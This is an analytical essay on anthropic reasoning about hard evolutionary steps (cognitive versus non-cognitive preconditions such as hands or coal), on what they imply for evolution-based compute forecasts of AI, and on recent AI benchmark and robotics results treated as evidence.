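Suppose that two steps on the way to technology may have been hard. One, C, is a late cognitive step, such as whatever brain change let our ancestors use language. The other, T, is a non-cognitive precondition, such as hands or coal. Suppose also that C has a 0.3 probability of having been hard, that T has a 0.2 probability, and that the two are independent. For now, "hard" covers anything that nearly all planets fail, including an unlikely try-once condition.

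### How one hard step changes the odds on another

In 100 equally likely cases, C is hard in 30 and T in 20. Both are hard in 6 and neither in 56. Suppose we become convinced that technological civilizations are very rare, so at least one of the two must have been hard. That leaves 44 cases. C is hard in 30 of them, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.68. If we then learn that T was hard, only 20 cases remain, and C is hard in 6 of those. Its probability falls back to 0.30.

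A third candidate is an early biological step, such as the origin of life, which we can give a 0.6 probability of having been hard. The chance that none of the three was hard is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224. If we know only that at least one was hard, the probability that C was hard is 0.3/(1 − 0.224), or about 0.39.

| What we learn | Probability that C was hard, with C and T only | The same, with an early-life step added |
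|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| At least one step was hard | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| T was hard | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Something was hard, but not T | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Finding a hard non-cognitive step removes a reason to think that C was hard, but it isn't evidence that C was easy. The estimate therefore returns to its value before we considered the rarity of civilizations, and never falls below it. If there are many other candidates, the effect is also small, because the rarity of civilizations was only weak evidence that C was hard. With the early-life step included, the estimate falls only from 0.39 to 0.30.

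Evidence about a precondition will rarely be conclusive. If new work on planetary geology raised the probability for T from 0.2 to 0.5, C would fall from 0.68 to 0.46 with two candidates, and from 0.39 to 0.35 with three.

The limit depends on three assumptions. The first is that we know only that something was hard, not how rare civilizations are. Suppose we knew that one planet in a billion produces a civilization and that one in a thousand meets condition T. T would leave a factor of a million unexplained, so either C or the early-life step would also have to be hard, and the estimate for C would stay at 0.42. If we knew instead that one planet in a thousand produces a civilization, T would account for all of the rarity, and the estimate for C would fall well below 0.30. Nobody has an estimate of how rare civilizations are that is good enough to use here.

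The calculation also assumes independence, which is reasonable for coal but less so for hands. Suppose there is an even chance that evolution is generally poor at finding complicated designs. If it is, C has a probability of 0.5 and T of 0.3. Otherwise, both have a probability of 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2, but learning that T was hard now leaves C at 0.40, because if hands were hard to evolve, that is some evidence that brains were too.

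There may also have been no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues propose. Someone who thinks this is as likely as not would start C at about 0.19, half of 0.39. Learning that T was hard would raise the figure to 0.30, because it would rule out this possibility. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, gives a reason to doubt that there were no hard steps. The usual gap between major evolutionary steps is about as long as the time Earth has left, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no repeatable hard steps.

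### If the non-cognitive step came first

Timing can lower the estimate for C below its starting point, because two hard steps rarely fall close together. In Carter's model, if we fix the date of the last hard step, the others are equally likely to fall at any earlier time.

Take five hard steps over 4 billion years, and suppose that T was one of them and came shortly before C. For example, T might be a human-like hand that evolved after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. If C was the fifth hard step, the chance that any of the other four fell in the 6 million years before it is

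1 − (1 − 6/4,000)⁴ ≈ 0.6%.

Two hard steps so close together would be a surprising coincidence. If T really was hard, C was probably easy.

How far this lowers the estimate depends on how quickly an easy C would have happened. If an easy C had an even chance of following T within 6 million years, the observed timing is about 80 times as likely with an easy C as with a hard one. The probability that C was hard then falls from 0.30 to about 0.005. If an easy C would have taken 100 million years on average, the chance of its happening so soon is about 6 percent, and the probability that C was hard falls to about 0.04. Either way, the timing has a much larger effect than the fact that T was hard.

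The choice of five steps matters little. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* puts the number at roughly 3 to 9, and Carter prefers five or six within a range of four to eight. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by Waltham in which models with up to 12 steps still fit the data.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of another within 6 million years of the last | Chance of another within 300,000 years of the last |
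|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 0.08% |

The chance for 6 million years would reach one half only if there were about 460 hard steps, and the time remaining on Earth rules that out.

All of this applies only if T was hard. The evidence suggests that the human hand was not a hard step, and if so, we can learn nothing about C from the short interval between hands and large brains.

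*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes an argument by Ege Erdil that would imply C was easy whatever T was. Erdil suggests that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed in the past 10 million years. Since hard steps are evenly spaced on average, he expects the last one to have happened about 300 million years ago, long before those abilities appeared.

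This argument is incomplete, because a hard step can be recent if it was the last one. Intelligent observers should appear soon after the final hard step rather than hundreds of millions of years later. Whether C's timing suggests that it was easy depends on how long C had been possible before it happened. If a repeatable hard step happens, it is about equally likely to do so at any point in the time available, including the billion years or so that remain. If only apes could have taken step C, and they had been able to for 10 million years, the chance of a hard step happening so early is about 10/1,010, or 1 percent. Erdil would then be right to think that C was probably easy. But if any animal with a nervous system could have taken it, C may have been possible for 600 million years. The chance is then 600/1,600, or about 37 percent, so the timing needs no special explanation.

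### If the non-cognitive step came afterwards

Farming and the use of coal came after human-level intelligence. Suppose that T was something of this kind, that it was a repeatable hard step, and that people completed it within 300,000 years of the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. With five hard steps, the chance of two falling so close together is

1 − (1 − 0.3/4,000)⁴ ≈ 0.03%.

The chance of such a short lag is no better if C was easy, because T could then have happened at any time in the next billion years, and 300,000 years is 0.03 percent of that. So T was probably not a repeatable hard step, as the length of the lag already suggested.

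If some step was hard and T was not, a late step such as farming no longer explains why civilizations are rare, and the probability that C was hard rises slightly, from 0.39 to 0.42 with three candidates. A step that came after the mind can therefore do little to show that the mind was easy, unless it was improbable in some way that timing doesn't reveal.

### Conditions that leave no trace in the dates

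Try-once conditions are improbable in this way, because the planets that meet them do not have to wait. Usable coal might exist on only one planet in a thousand, but people on that planet could start burning it as soon as they knew how.

*Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of early life, which might have had to hit on the right sort of genetic code from the start because life with a worse code would have become too well established for anything better to replace it. Knowing when things evolved is little help in judging steps like this.

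A try-once condition therefore allows only the weaker kind of update. If we learned that very few planets have enough land, C would return to 0.30 but go no lower.

A cognitive step could also have been improbable in this way, if most early nervous systems were the kind of dead end that Shulman and Bostrom imagine. Suppose the 0.30 probability that C was hard consists of 0.05 for such dead ends and 0.25 for a repeatable hard step. If a hard T came shortly before C, the timing almost eliminates the 0.25 but does not affect the 0.05, so the probability that C was hard falls to about 0.07 rather than 0.005. Even the most favourable dates therefore cannot show that minds were easy to evolve.

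### If intelligent species die out quickly

The argument from the 300,000-year lag has an important exception. It assumes that a species can keep trying for as long as its planet is habitable, but a species can die out sooner, and it must succeed before it does.

Suppose that, on average, an intelligent species lasts a million years and would need 100 million years to complete T. Its chance of completing T is then about 1 percent. But the species that succeed must do so within about a million years, and roughly a quarter of them will take less than 300,000. Our own lag would therefore be unremarkable even though nearly all species fail to complete T.

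Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall study a more general form of this effect, in which catastrophes undo earlier steps and so make improbable transitions look quick on the planets that complete them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that although the chance of avoiding catastrophe shrinks exponentially with time, a longer period also gives evolution more opportunities to complete the hard steps. They think that at plausible rates of catastrophe, these opportunities greatly reduce the effect.

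If T succeeds only once in 100 attempts, we should expect about 100 failed species for every successful one, but there is no sign of them on Earth. Either they left no evidence, or there were none because species with human-level intelligence are very rare. In the second case, our ancestors were lucky twice, first in becoming intelligent and then in developing technology.

So if we assume that T usually fails, the missing species become evidence that C was hard. Suppose each failed species had a 10 percent chance of leaving recognisable evidence. If C was easy, the chance of finding no such evidence is about 9 percent. If C was hard, we would expect to find none. The probability that C was hard then rises from 0.30 to about 0.82. This result is only as reliable as the 10 percent guess, and it assumes that there has been enough time for many intelligent species to evolve. But it shows that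 finding a hard non-cognitive step does not always make minds look easier to produce.

### What repeating evolution would cost

The distinction between C and T greatly affects one estimate that researchers have used to forecast AI. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to match all the work animal brains have done since the first nerve cells. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, the calculation multiplies three rough figures: the 10¹⁶ seconds since those cells appeared, a population of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, and 10⁴ operations per second for each animal. Because most animals in history have been very small, the last figure is about right for a nematode, a tiny worm. The product is 10⁴¹ operations.

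This is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's older estimate, which was a rate. Over the year they allowed, that rate gives a total of between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Cotra's figure is the number of operations needed to simulate evolution once, and one run is enough only if evolution would usually succeed. If C happens on one planet in a million, engineers would need to simulate about a million planets to get one human-level mind, which would raise the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations.

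Even if T happens on only one planet in a million, the estimate stays at 10⁴¹. Engineers are looking for a mind and can stop when they find one, so they do not have to wait for a simulated planet to form coal. If minds evolve only in animals with hands or on dry land, engineers can build those conditions into the simulation from the start.

They would also have to simulate the surroundings, but this might take relatively little computation. Ahuja and Schmidt did the calculation for two examples suggested by Nuño Sempere. Running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and running a computer used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. However, nobody knows how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. One critic, who wanted to simulate living things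 and their environment molecule by molecule, arrived at 10⁶⁰ operations.

### How large could the correction be?

A factor of a million is only an example, but it matches the largest correction Erdil thinks likely. He started from a scenario from Hanson in which a civilization that expands through space arises on one planet in 10²⁰, after about six hard steps. Simulating 10²⁰ planets would be hopeless, but the AI researcher John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) had pointed out that one longer run is much more useful than many separate ones.

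In Carter's model with six hard steps, the chance of success grows as the sixth power of time. To make up for odds of one in 10²⁰, a run would have to last only about 10^(20/6), or roughly 2,000, times as long. A real planet would not stay habitable that long because its star grows too hot, but a simulated planet has no such limit. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than a factor of a million.

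However, this calculation treats all six hard steps alike, even though engineers can skip the non-cognitive ones. If C is the only cognitive step, only its share of the rarity should count toward the estimate. If the six steps contribute equally to the rarity, C's share would be about one in 2,000, and the estimate would be about 2 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

But we have no reason to think the steps were equally improbable. As with the locks, the dates can't put an upper limit on how difficult a step was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues confirmed this by showing that as a step's usual waiting time grows without limit, the probability of the observed dates approaches a constant above zero.

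Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also describe how a cognitive step could be that improbable. If a transition needs a particular combination of changes, each either present or absent, every additional change halves its rate. Needing twenty changes makes it about a million times slower. They suggest that human language might have depended on such a combination of genetic variants, each useless by itself. But many researchers think language evolved gradually because each improvement was useful, in which case this calculation does not apply.

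If a single cognitive step held nearly all of the difficulty, longer runs would be no better than more runs. With one hard step, the chance of success is proportional to time, so a run a million times as long takes as much computation as a million shorter runs and is no more likely to produce a success.

### Why neither figure is a forecast

The figures of 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ are estimates of what it would take to copy evolution, which engineers do not have to do. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the estimate based on evolution as a soft upper bound. Cotra gave it only 10 percent of the weight in the final forecast and relied mostly on comparisons with the human brain and existing neural networks.

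Much of the 10⁴¹ would also not need repeating, because nearly all of it went on in tiny animals with no prospect of human-level intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, all the humans alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, out of about 10²⁵ in the animal world. If engineers could start from something like an ape's brain and simulate only a population of that size, each simulated year would need about ten million times fewer neurons. This alone could cancel the millionfold increase from a hard C, although the engineers would first need a working model of an ape's brain. Avoiding evolution's other inefficiencies could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom don't know how many.

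The correction can also be expressed as years of growth in computing power. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that the computing power available for training the largest AI systems has been growing about 3.6 times a year. If that growth continued and engineers were trying to rerun evolution by brute force, a hard cognitive step with odds of one in a million would delay them by about 11 years. A step with odds of one in 10²⁰ would delay them by about 36 years.

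But the starting point was far below either figure. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's estimate for evolution was about 10¹⁸ times higher. According to the retrospective, Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive was too late mainly because it underestimated how fast training methods would improve. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by about 30 percent a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Leaving out the evolution estimate and the other extreme ones would hardly have changed the forecast.

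A hard cognitive step would matter to engineers mainly if it meant that workable designs are so scarce that any search method, including theirs, would struggle to find one. Evolution might have needed a million planets to find a design that people can find by experiment, by studying the brain or by training a network on human writing. Or designs might be so scarce that these methods would fail too. We can't tell which is true from the calculation for rerunning evolution, because it measures only how hard the design was for natural selection to find.

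## How the result depends on which observers are counted

The calculations so far have used our existence only as evidence that at least one technological civilization arose. Some philosophers think we should also ask how typical we are among observers. The answer depends on who counts as an observer, and the doubtful cases include the ones that matter most here, minds as capable as ours that never developed technology.

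### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you take yourself to be drawn from. If the class is everyone God created, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1 and raises its probability to 100/101.

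The Self-Indication Assumption adds that because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely. Shulman's talk compares existing to getting a phone call from a radio show that calls one number after heads and 100 after tails, so that anyone who gets a call should suspect tails.

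If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling gives the familiar result that our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it is easy, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if intelligence evolved on most planets with life than if it evolved on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts this should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured its being that hard by a trillion trillion to one.

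Self-indication favours worlds in which civilizations like ours are common but something later stops them from spreading, such as the impossibility of travel between stars. If civilizations were common and spread through space, few observers would find an empty galaxy, as we do. It also doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years.

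More strangely, the rule also implies that anyone who gives any probability at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for the rule flawed or inconclusive. Defenders of the rule reply that the alternatives are worse. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects the rule must accept the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably die out fairly soon.

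### Two explanations of the same rarity

Suppose two hypotheses imply the same number of technological civilizations. On hypothesis A, human-level minds are rare, but technology always follows. On hypothesis B, human-level minds are a thousand times as common, but technology follows in only one case in a thousand.

B is better news for AI engineers. If B is true, evolution finds a workable design for a mind a thousand times as often, and engineers can avoid whatever keeps most of those minds from building things. But if the obstacle is something like a lack of coal, we can't use the Earth's fossils to test B, because the other minds would be on other planets.

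Self-sampling cannot distinguish A from B if the reference class contains only members of technological species, because everyone in the class belongs to a technological species on both hypotheses. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar version of the coin toss, in which the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, so the discovery leaves the odds unchanged.

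The result is very different if the class includes all human-level minds. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, an estimate by a demographic research group, puts the number of humans ever born at about 117 billion. Suppose that each non-technological species has a million members alive at any time, that they live for 30 years on average, and that the species lasts a million years. It will have had about 33 billion members. On hypothesis B, there are 999 such species for every technological one, so the share of observers who belong to a technological species is

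117 / (117 + 999 × 33.3) ≈ 0.35%.

Under hypothesis A, the share is 100 percent. Finding ourselves in a technological species therefore favours A over B by about 286 to 1. If we had thought A and B equally likely beforehand, the probability of B would fall from 50 percent to about 0.35 percent.

The odds between the two hypotheses stay the same even if we account for most humans having lived before modern technology. According to PRB, about 98 billion people were born before 1750. If we ask how surprising it is to be born after that date, and not just into a species that eventually developed technology, our position becomes less typical by the same factor on both hypotheses.

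The assumed size of the other species matters much more.

| Members of each non-technological species | Share of observers in a technological species on B | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (10,000 alive at a time, for 300,000 years) | 54% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 9 billion (about as many as the humans born before 8000 BCE) | 1.3% | 78 to 1 |
| 33 billion (a million alive at a time, for a million years) | 0.35% | 286 to 1 |
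| Any number, if each species counts once | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |

Counting individuals can give a very different answer from counting species. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2007) gives an example with equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with a single astronomer. Nobody knows the size of their own civilization until its astronomer makes an observation that reveals it. Before then, the astronomer should consider a large and a small civilization equally likely, but an ordinary citizen should expect a large one, because most citizens live in large ones. Garriga and Vilenkin think both expectations are right, because the astronomer and the citizen know different things about who they are.

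Self-indication gives A and B equal weight whatever the size of the other species. With the 33 billion figure, B has 286 times as many human-level observers as A, so it starts with an advantage of 286 to 1, but it loses this once we take into account that we belong to a technological species. Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* why this happens for any reference class that includes everyone with our evidence. Let C be the number of observers in the class, and D the number who have our evidence. Self-sampling weights a hypothesis by D/C. Self-indication multiplies this by C, which leaves D, and D is the same under A and B.

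This limits the support that self-indication gives to the evolutionary argument. Self-indication strongly favours a third hypothesis, on which minds are as common as on B and technology always follows, because there would then be a thousand times as many observers like us. But if the empty sky or some other evidence shows that civilizations are not that common, self-indication gives us no reason to think that the rare step was technology rather than the mind.

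### Should minds without technology count?

One reason to count intelligent creatures without hands is consistency with how humans are counted. The figure of 117 billion includes about 9 billion people born before 8000 BCE, nearly all of them before anyone farmed. If those foragers are observers, it is hard to see why equally intelligent creatures without hands would not be.

A very narrow class also makes it difficult to learn from experiments. In a large enough universe, every possible misleading result is seen by some observer, so knowing only that somebody has seen what we have seen doesn't help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's solution, which Neal describes, is to compare ourselves with observers who saw something else. Since most results are not misleading, ours probably isn't either. The class must therefore include observers whose evidence differs from ours, but it need not include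 minds without technology.

Neal has another argument against narrow classes, based on imaginary companions. Suppose that on one hypothesis there is one non-technological observer for every technological one, and that on another there are a hundred. The observers form as many pairs as possible, one of each kind, and the two members of a pair share everything they know. If each counts only their own kind, the technological observer sees no reason to prefer either hypothesis, since observers like her always have a companion. Her companion favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, because on the second only one in a hundred of his kind has a partner, so they disagree despite having the same information. If both count both kinds, they agree on odds of about 50 to 1 for the first hypothesis. Anyone who relies on self-sampling alone therefore seems to need the wider class, which counts against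 B.

*Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki 2007) argues that this kind of reasoning is a mistake. Hartle and Srednicki imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. They argue that it would be absurd to reject the theory just because it makes us untypical of intelligent beings in the solar system. If there are H humans and J Jovians, self-sampling multiplies the theory's probability by H/(H + J). This would be correct if someone had picked a being at random from the solar system and told us that it was human. But nobody did, and they call the assumption that we were chosen in this way the "selection fallacy". They add that they are both human, yet it would clearly be wrong to apply the factor once for each of them.

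The non-technological minds of hypothesis B are in the same position as the Jovians. On Hartle and Srednicki's view, A and B explain our evidence equally well if they make it equally likely that a civilization with that evidence exists somewhere, regardless of how many other minds there are.

Garriga and Vilenkin disagree, arguing that we should consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary, because most observers who follow this policy will guess correctly. They don't accept that it forces us to reject the Jovian theory, since self-indication would first raise the theory's probability by the same factor that typicality lowers it. This is a good reply for people who accept self-indication, but it doesn't answer the objection for those who rely on self-sampling alone. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends typicality with a simple test. If you compare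 your personal data with those of the world's population, you will probably find that you are fairly typical. The paper then uses a thought experiment to extend this to observers on other worlds, a step that Hartle and Srednicki would reject.

An intermediate position is to assume that we are typical only of the observers who match what we already know about ourselves. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) describes such a scheme, in which our existence is no evidence against Jovians because we already know that we are not Jovians. We also know that we belong to a technological species, so the same reasoning would exclude the other minds on hypothesis B and leave B as well supported as A.

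Researchers often choose a narrow class of observers to suit their question. In their comparison of land and oceans, Lingam and colleagues include only creatures with both human-like cognition and technology in our class. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes earlier work that used civilizations at the human stage as the class. These choices suit questions about signals or visible civilizations, but they rule out in advance any evidence about how many minds never build technology.

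### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal would abandon reference classes. He argues that choosing one reflects no belief about the world, so the choice should not affect what we believe about the world. He would instead condition on everything you know, including all your memories, and ask how likely it is under each hypothesis that someone with those memories exists. Creatures without technology could not have your memories, which include cars and telephones. If there are N members of technological species, and each has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the chance that someone has them is about Nε. N is the same under A and B, so the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

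Like self-indication, Neal's method favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider this a serious fault. In their example, Alice is initially uncertain, by many powers of ten, how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet and how likely it is to lead to conscious observers. Even if she had spent her whole life in a prison cell, Neal's method would let her conclude from her own existence that life almost certainly arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

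To avoid this, they condition both on Alice's existence and on her being "selected" from all the observers in a class. Suppose Alice is Welsh and the class consists of the people of Wales and the United States. The probability that she exists is proportional to the number of Welsh people, and the probability that she is then selected is one divided by the total population of both countries. Their product is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If Alice initially thought every share equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people than the United States would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

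Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If Alice widens her class to the whole world, the Welsh share of it is the British share of the world multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. The extra factor does not change what she learns about the Welsh share of Britain, at least if her initial beliefs about that share and the British share are independent.

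A and B, however, differ in two such shares at once. If the class is all human-level minds, only the technological share of those minds counts, and B loses by 286 to 1. If the class is all animals, what counts is

(share of animals with human-level minds) × (share of those that belong to a technological species).

The first share is 286 times as large on hypothesis B as on A, and the second is 1/286 as large, so their product is the same and A and B tie. This assumes that the total number of animals is the same on both hypotheses and that human-level minds are a negligible part of it. The rule that the class must be large enough for the question favours this wider class, because A and B differ both in how common minds are among animals and in how many of those minds build things.

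Brewer and colleagues may not want to accept the result of counting all animals. It would again favour the third hypothesis, with common minds and common technology, by 1,000 to 1, which is much like the conclusion they criticize in Neal's method. When they estimate how common life is, they use a class of "conscious observers" and deliberately leave the term vague because they expect its definition not to matter, but it does matter for the choice between A and B. They also say that a reference class need have nothing to do with consciousness and could even consist of rocks, so their framework does not obviously exclude worms or crows.

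In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his book on these problems, Bostrom proposes that an argument is more rigorous the less it depends on how the reference class is defined. The argument against B depends heavily on that definition. It works only if the class includes creatures who could reason as well as we do but never made a tool, and excludes nearly all the animals just below them in reasoning ability. Garriga and Vilenkin ask whether chimpanzees should be included, and nobody has given an answer that most researchers accept.

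## What existing AI systems add to the evidence

The choice of reference class matters much less once engineers have built the ability in question. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom had to infer the difficulty of AI from the history of life. Existing AI systems now also provide evidence about how hard the steps in that history were. If engineers have given a machine some human ability, workable designs for it cannot be so scarce that no search finds one, so the evolutionary step behind it is less likely to have required solving an extremely hard problem. Abilities that engineers still cannot build after decades of work are more likely to have required one.

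### What the systems can do

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, about twice the next-highest score listed. The index measures whether a system can finish a whole paid job, which depends in large part on professional knowledge.

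Knowledge is much less help on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal, then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent when the model could keep only its own written notes, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, so it was not just trying everything. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100 percent.

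Mathematics also tests the ability to keep a very long argument free of errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting every step so that a computer can check it. Andrew Wiles had already found the proof in the 1990s, but the model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

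None of these systems evolved a hand, cooked food or had a habitat of its own. They did need chips and electricity, which existing industry supplied.

### Learning from people who had hands

The obvious objection is that these systems learned from text, pictures and code that a technological civilization produced. People would hardly have written the text without hands, and they could not have built the computers without metal. The systems therefore don't show that a mind can arise without the preconditions of technology.

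This objection seriously weakens the inference about evolution. A system might do well by absorbing solutions that people took thousands of generations to find, in which case we could infer little from its success about how hard it was to evolve a brain that could find them. But engineers already have the text that records these solutions, so the objection gives them no reason to expect that building AI will be difficult.

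People also get most of what they know from accumulated culture. A fairer test is whether a system can add to what people know, and whether it can learn things that nobody wrote down for it. The black-hole results are evidence that it can add something. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that it can learn things nobody wrote down, since the games assume only very basic knowledge. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers' training data can grow to target a test, as happened with earlier versions. Language models also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so learning a new game quickly after that training is not the same as learning quickly from birth.

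The results also count against one version of the view that manual experience is part of how thought works, namely that every thinker needs hands of its own. They can't show whether a mind could understand objects if nobody had ever handled any, because the models learned from descriptions written by people with hands.

### Two different searches

Engineers and natural selection search in different ways, so something easy for one may be hard for the other. Machines could do long division decades before they could hold a conversation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a large study of an earlier ARC test, which found that the puzzles that were hard for people were not generally the ones that were hard for AI systems. If the difficulty of a task differs this much between people and AI systems, the difficulty of producing a mind could differ at least as much between natural selection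 and engineering.

The strength of the backward inference depends on how closely difficulty for engineers is related to difficulty for evolution. Suppose again that a cognitive step C, such as the brain change behind language, has a 0.30 probability of having been hard for evolution. Suppose also that if C was easy for evolution, engineers had an even chance of building the ability by now. The table shows what their success implies under different assumptions about their chance if C was hard for evolution. The numbers are illustrative.

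| Chance that engineers succeed by now if C was hard for evolution | Probability that C was hard, given that they succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5% (the two difficulties nearly always go together) | 0.04 |
| 25% (they are loosely related) | 0.18 |
| 50% (they are unrelated) | 0.30 |

If the two are unrelated, we can't infer from the success of AI how often minds evolve. But that success still shows that engineers can build the ability, which is what the evolutionary argument was meant to establish.

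Handling objects seems to be the opposite case. Skilled grasping has evolved in several lineages, yet engineers have found manipulation harder than chess or algebra. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. An ability can therefore take engineers a long time to reproduce even if it was not a hard step in evolution.

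### What may still be missing

Some human abilities may be absent from all of these tests, and one of those abilities could depend on a hard cognitive step. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on nearly three fifths of the freelance projects. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

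*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found more specific weaknesses in models from the first half of 2026. The models could learn a short route from a map after a few practice runs, but on a longer route two of the strongest models failed every time, even after 20. No model could steer a robot dog once around an office hallway using only its camera. Some missed the turnings, and others wrongly inferred that they had already turned a corner.

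A rat can find its way around a building, so this weakness is not a sign of a hard step in the human lineage. If it points to any hidden difficulty in evolution, that difficulty is much older, and many animals share the solution.

The speed of recent progress is also some evidence against a hidden obstacle. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months. If the necessary designs were extremely scarce, we would expect a long period when nothing worked. But the abilities AI still lacks could be different in kind from those already built, and progress on a test cannot rule out obstacles it doesn't test for.

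### Hand, touch or control?

Robot manipulation is the best place to look for a non-cognitive obstacle, because the hand was one of the leading candidates. If robots are clumsy because engineers can't make good mechanical hands, the obstacle is mechanical, but if the hands are good enough and the robots can't use them well, the difficulty is one of intelligence.

Mechanical hands have improved quickly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reports that one well-known hand costs more than $100,000, but another with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500. A research design costing under $400 can form all 33 grasps in a standard list of human grasps. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a hand that splits silk strands, threads a needle and stitches, after training with a master embroiderer.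 The demonstration shows what the hand can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds.

Durability is a greater problem. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" and says many designs sacrifice reliability. According to the magazine article that Lee excerpts, human-like hands are useful only for research and demonstrations for now. Human hands can repair themselves. Poor durability is a serious obstacle to putting robots in factories, but it has little to do with how hard it is to design a mind.

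Touch is harder to assess. Zaki Hussein, who founded a company that makes electronic skin, told the British research agency ARIA (2026) that the difficulty begins with the touch sensor being part of the contact it measures. But people can do a lot with a robot hand that gives them no sense of touch. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator who could only see the hand tried ten kinds of grasp 20 times each, and every kind succeeded at least 80 percent of the time. Picking up a dollar bill was among the most reliable. The operator did, however, have a lifetime of experience of how objects behave when gripped.

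The reverse experiment went much worse. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), a robot that had to grasp by touch alone succeeded 27 percent of the time. Objects often touched parts of the hand that had no sensors. But the robot also failed in simulation, and the researchers could not tell whether the hardware, the control program or both caused the failures.

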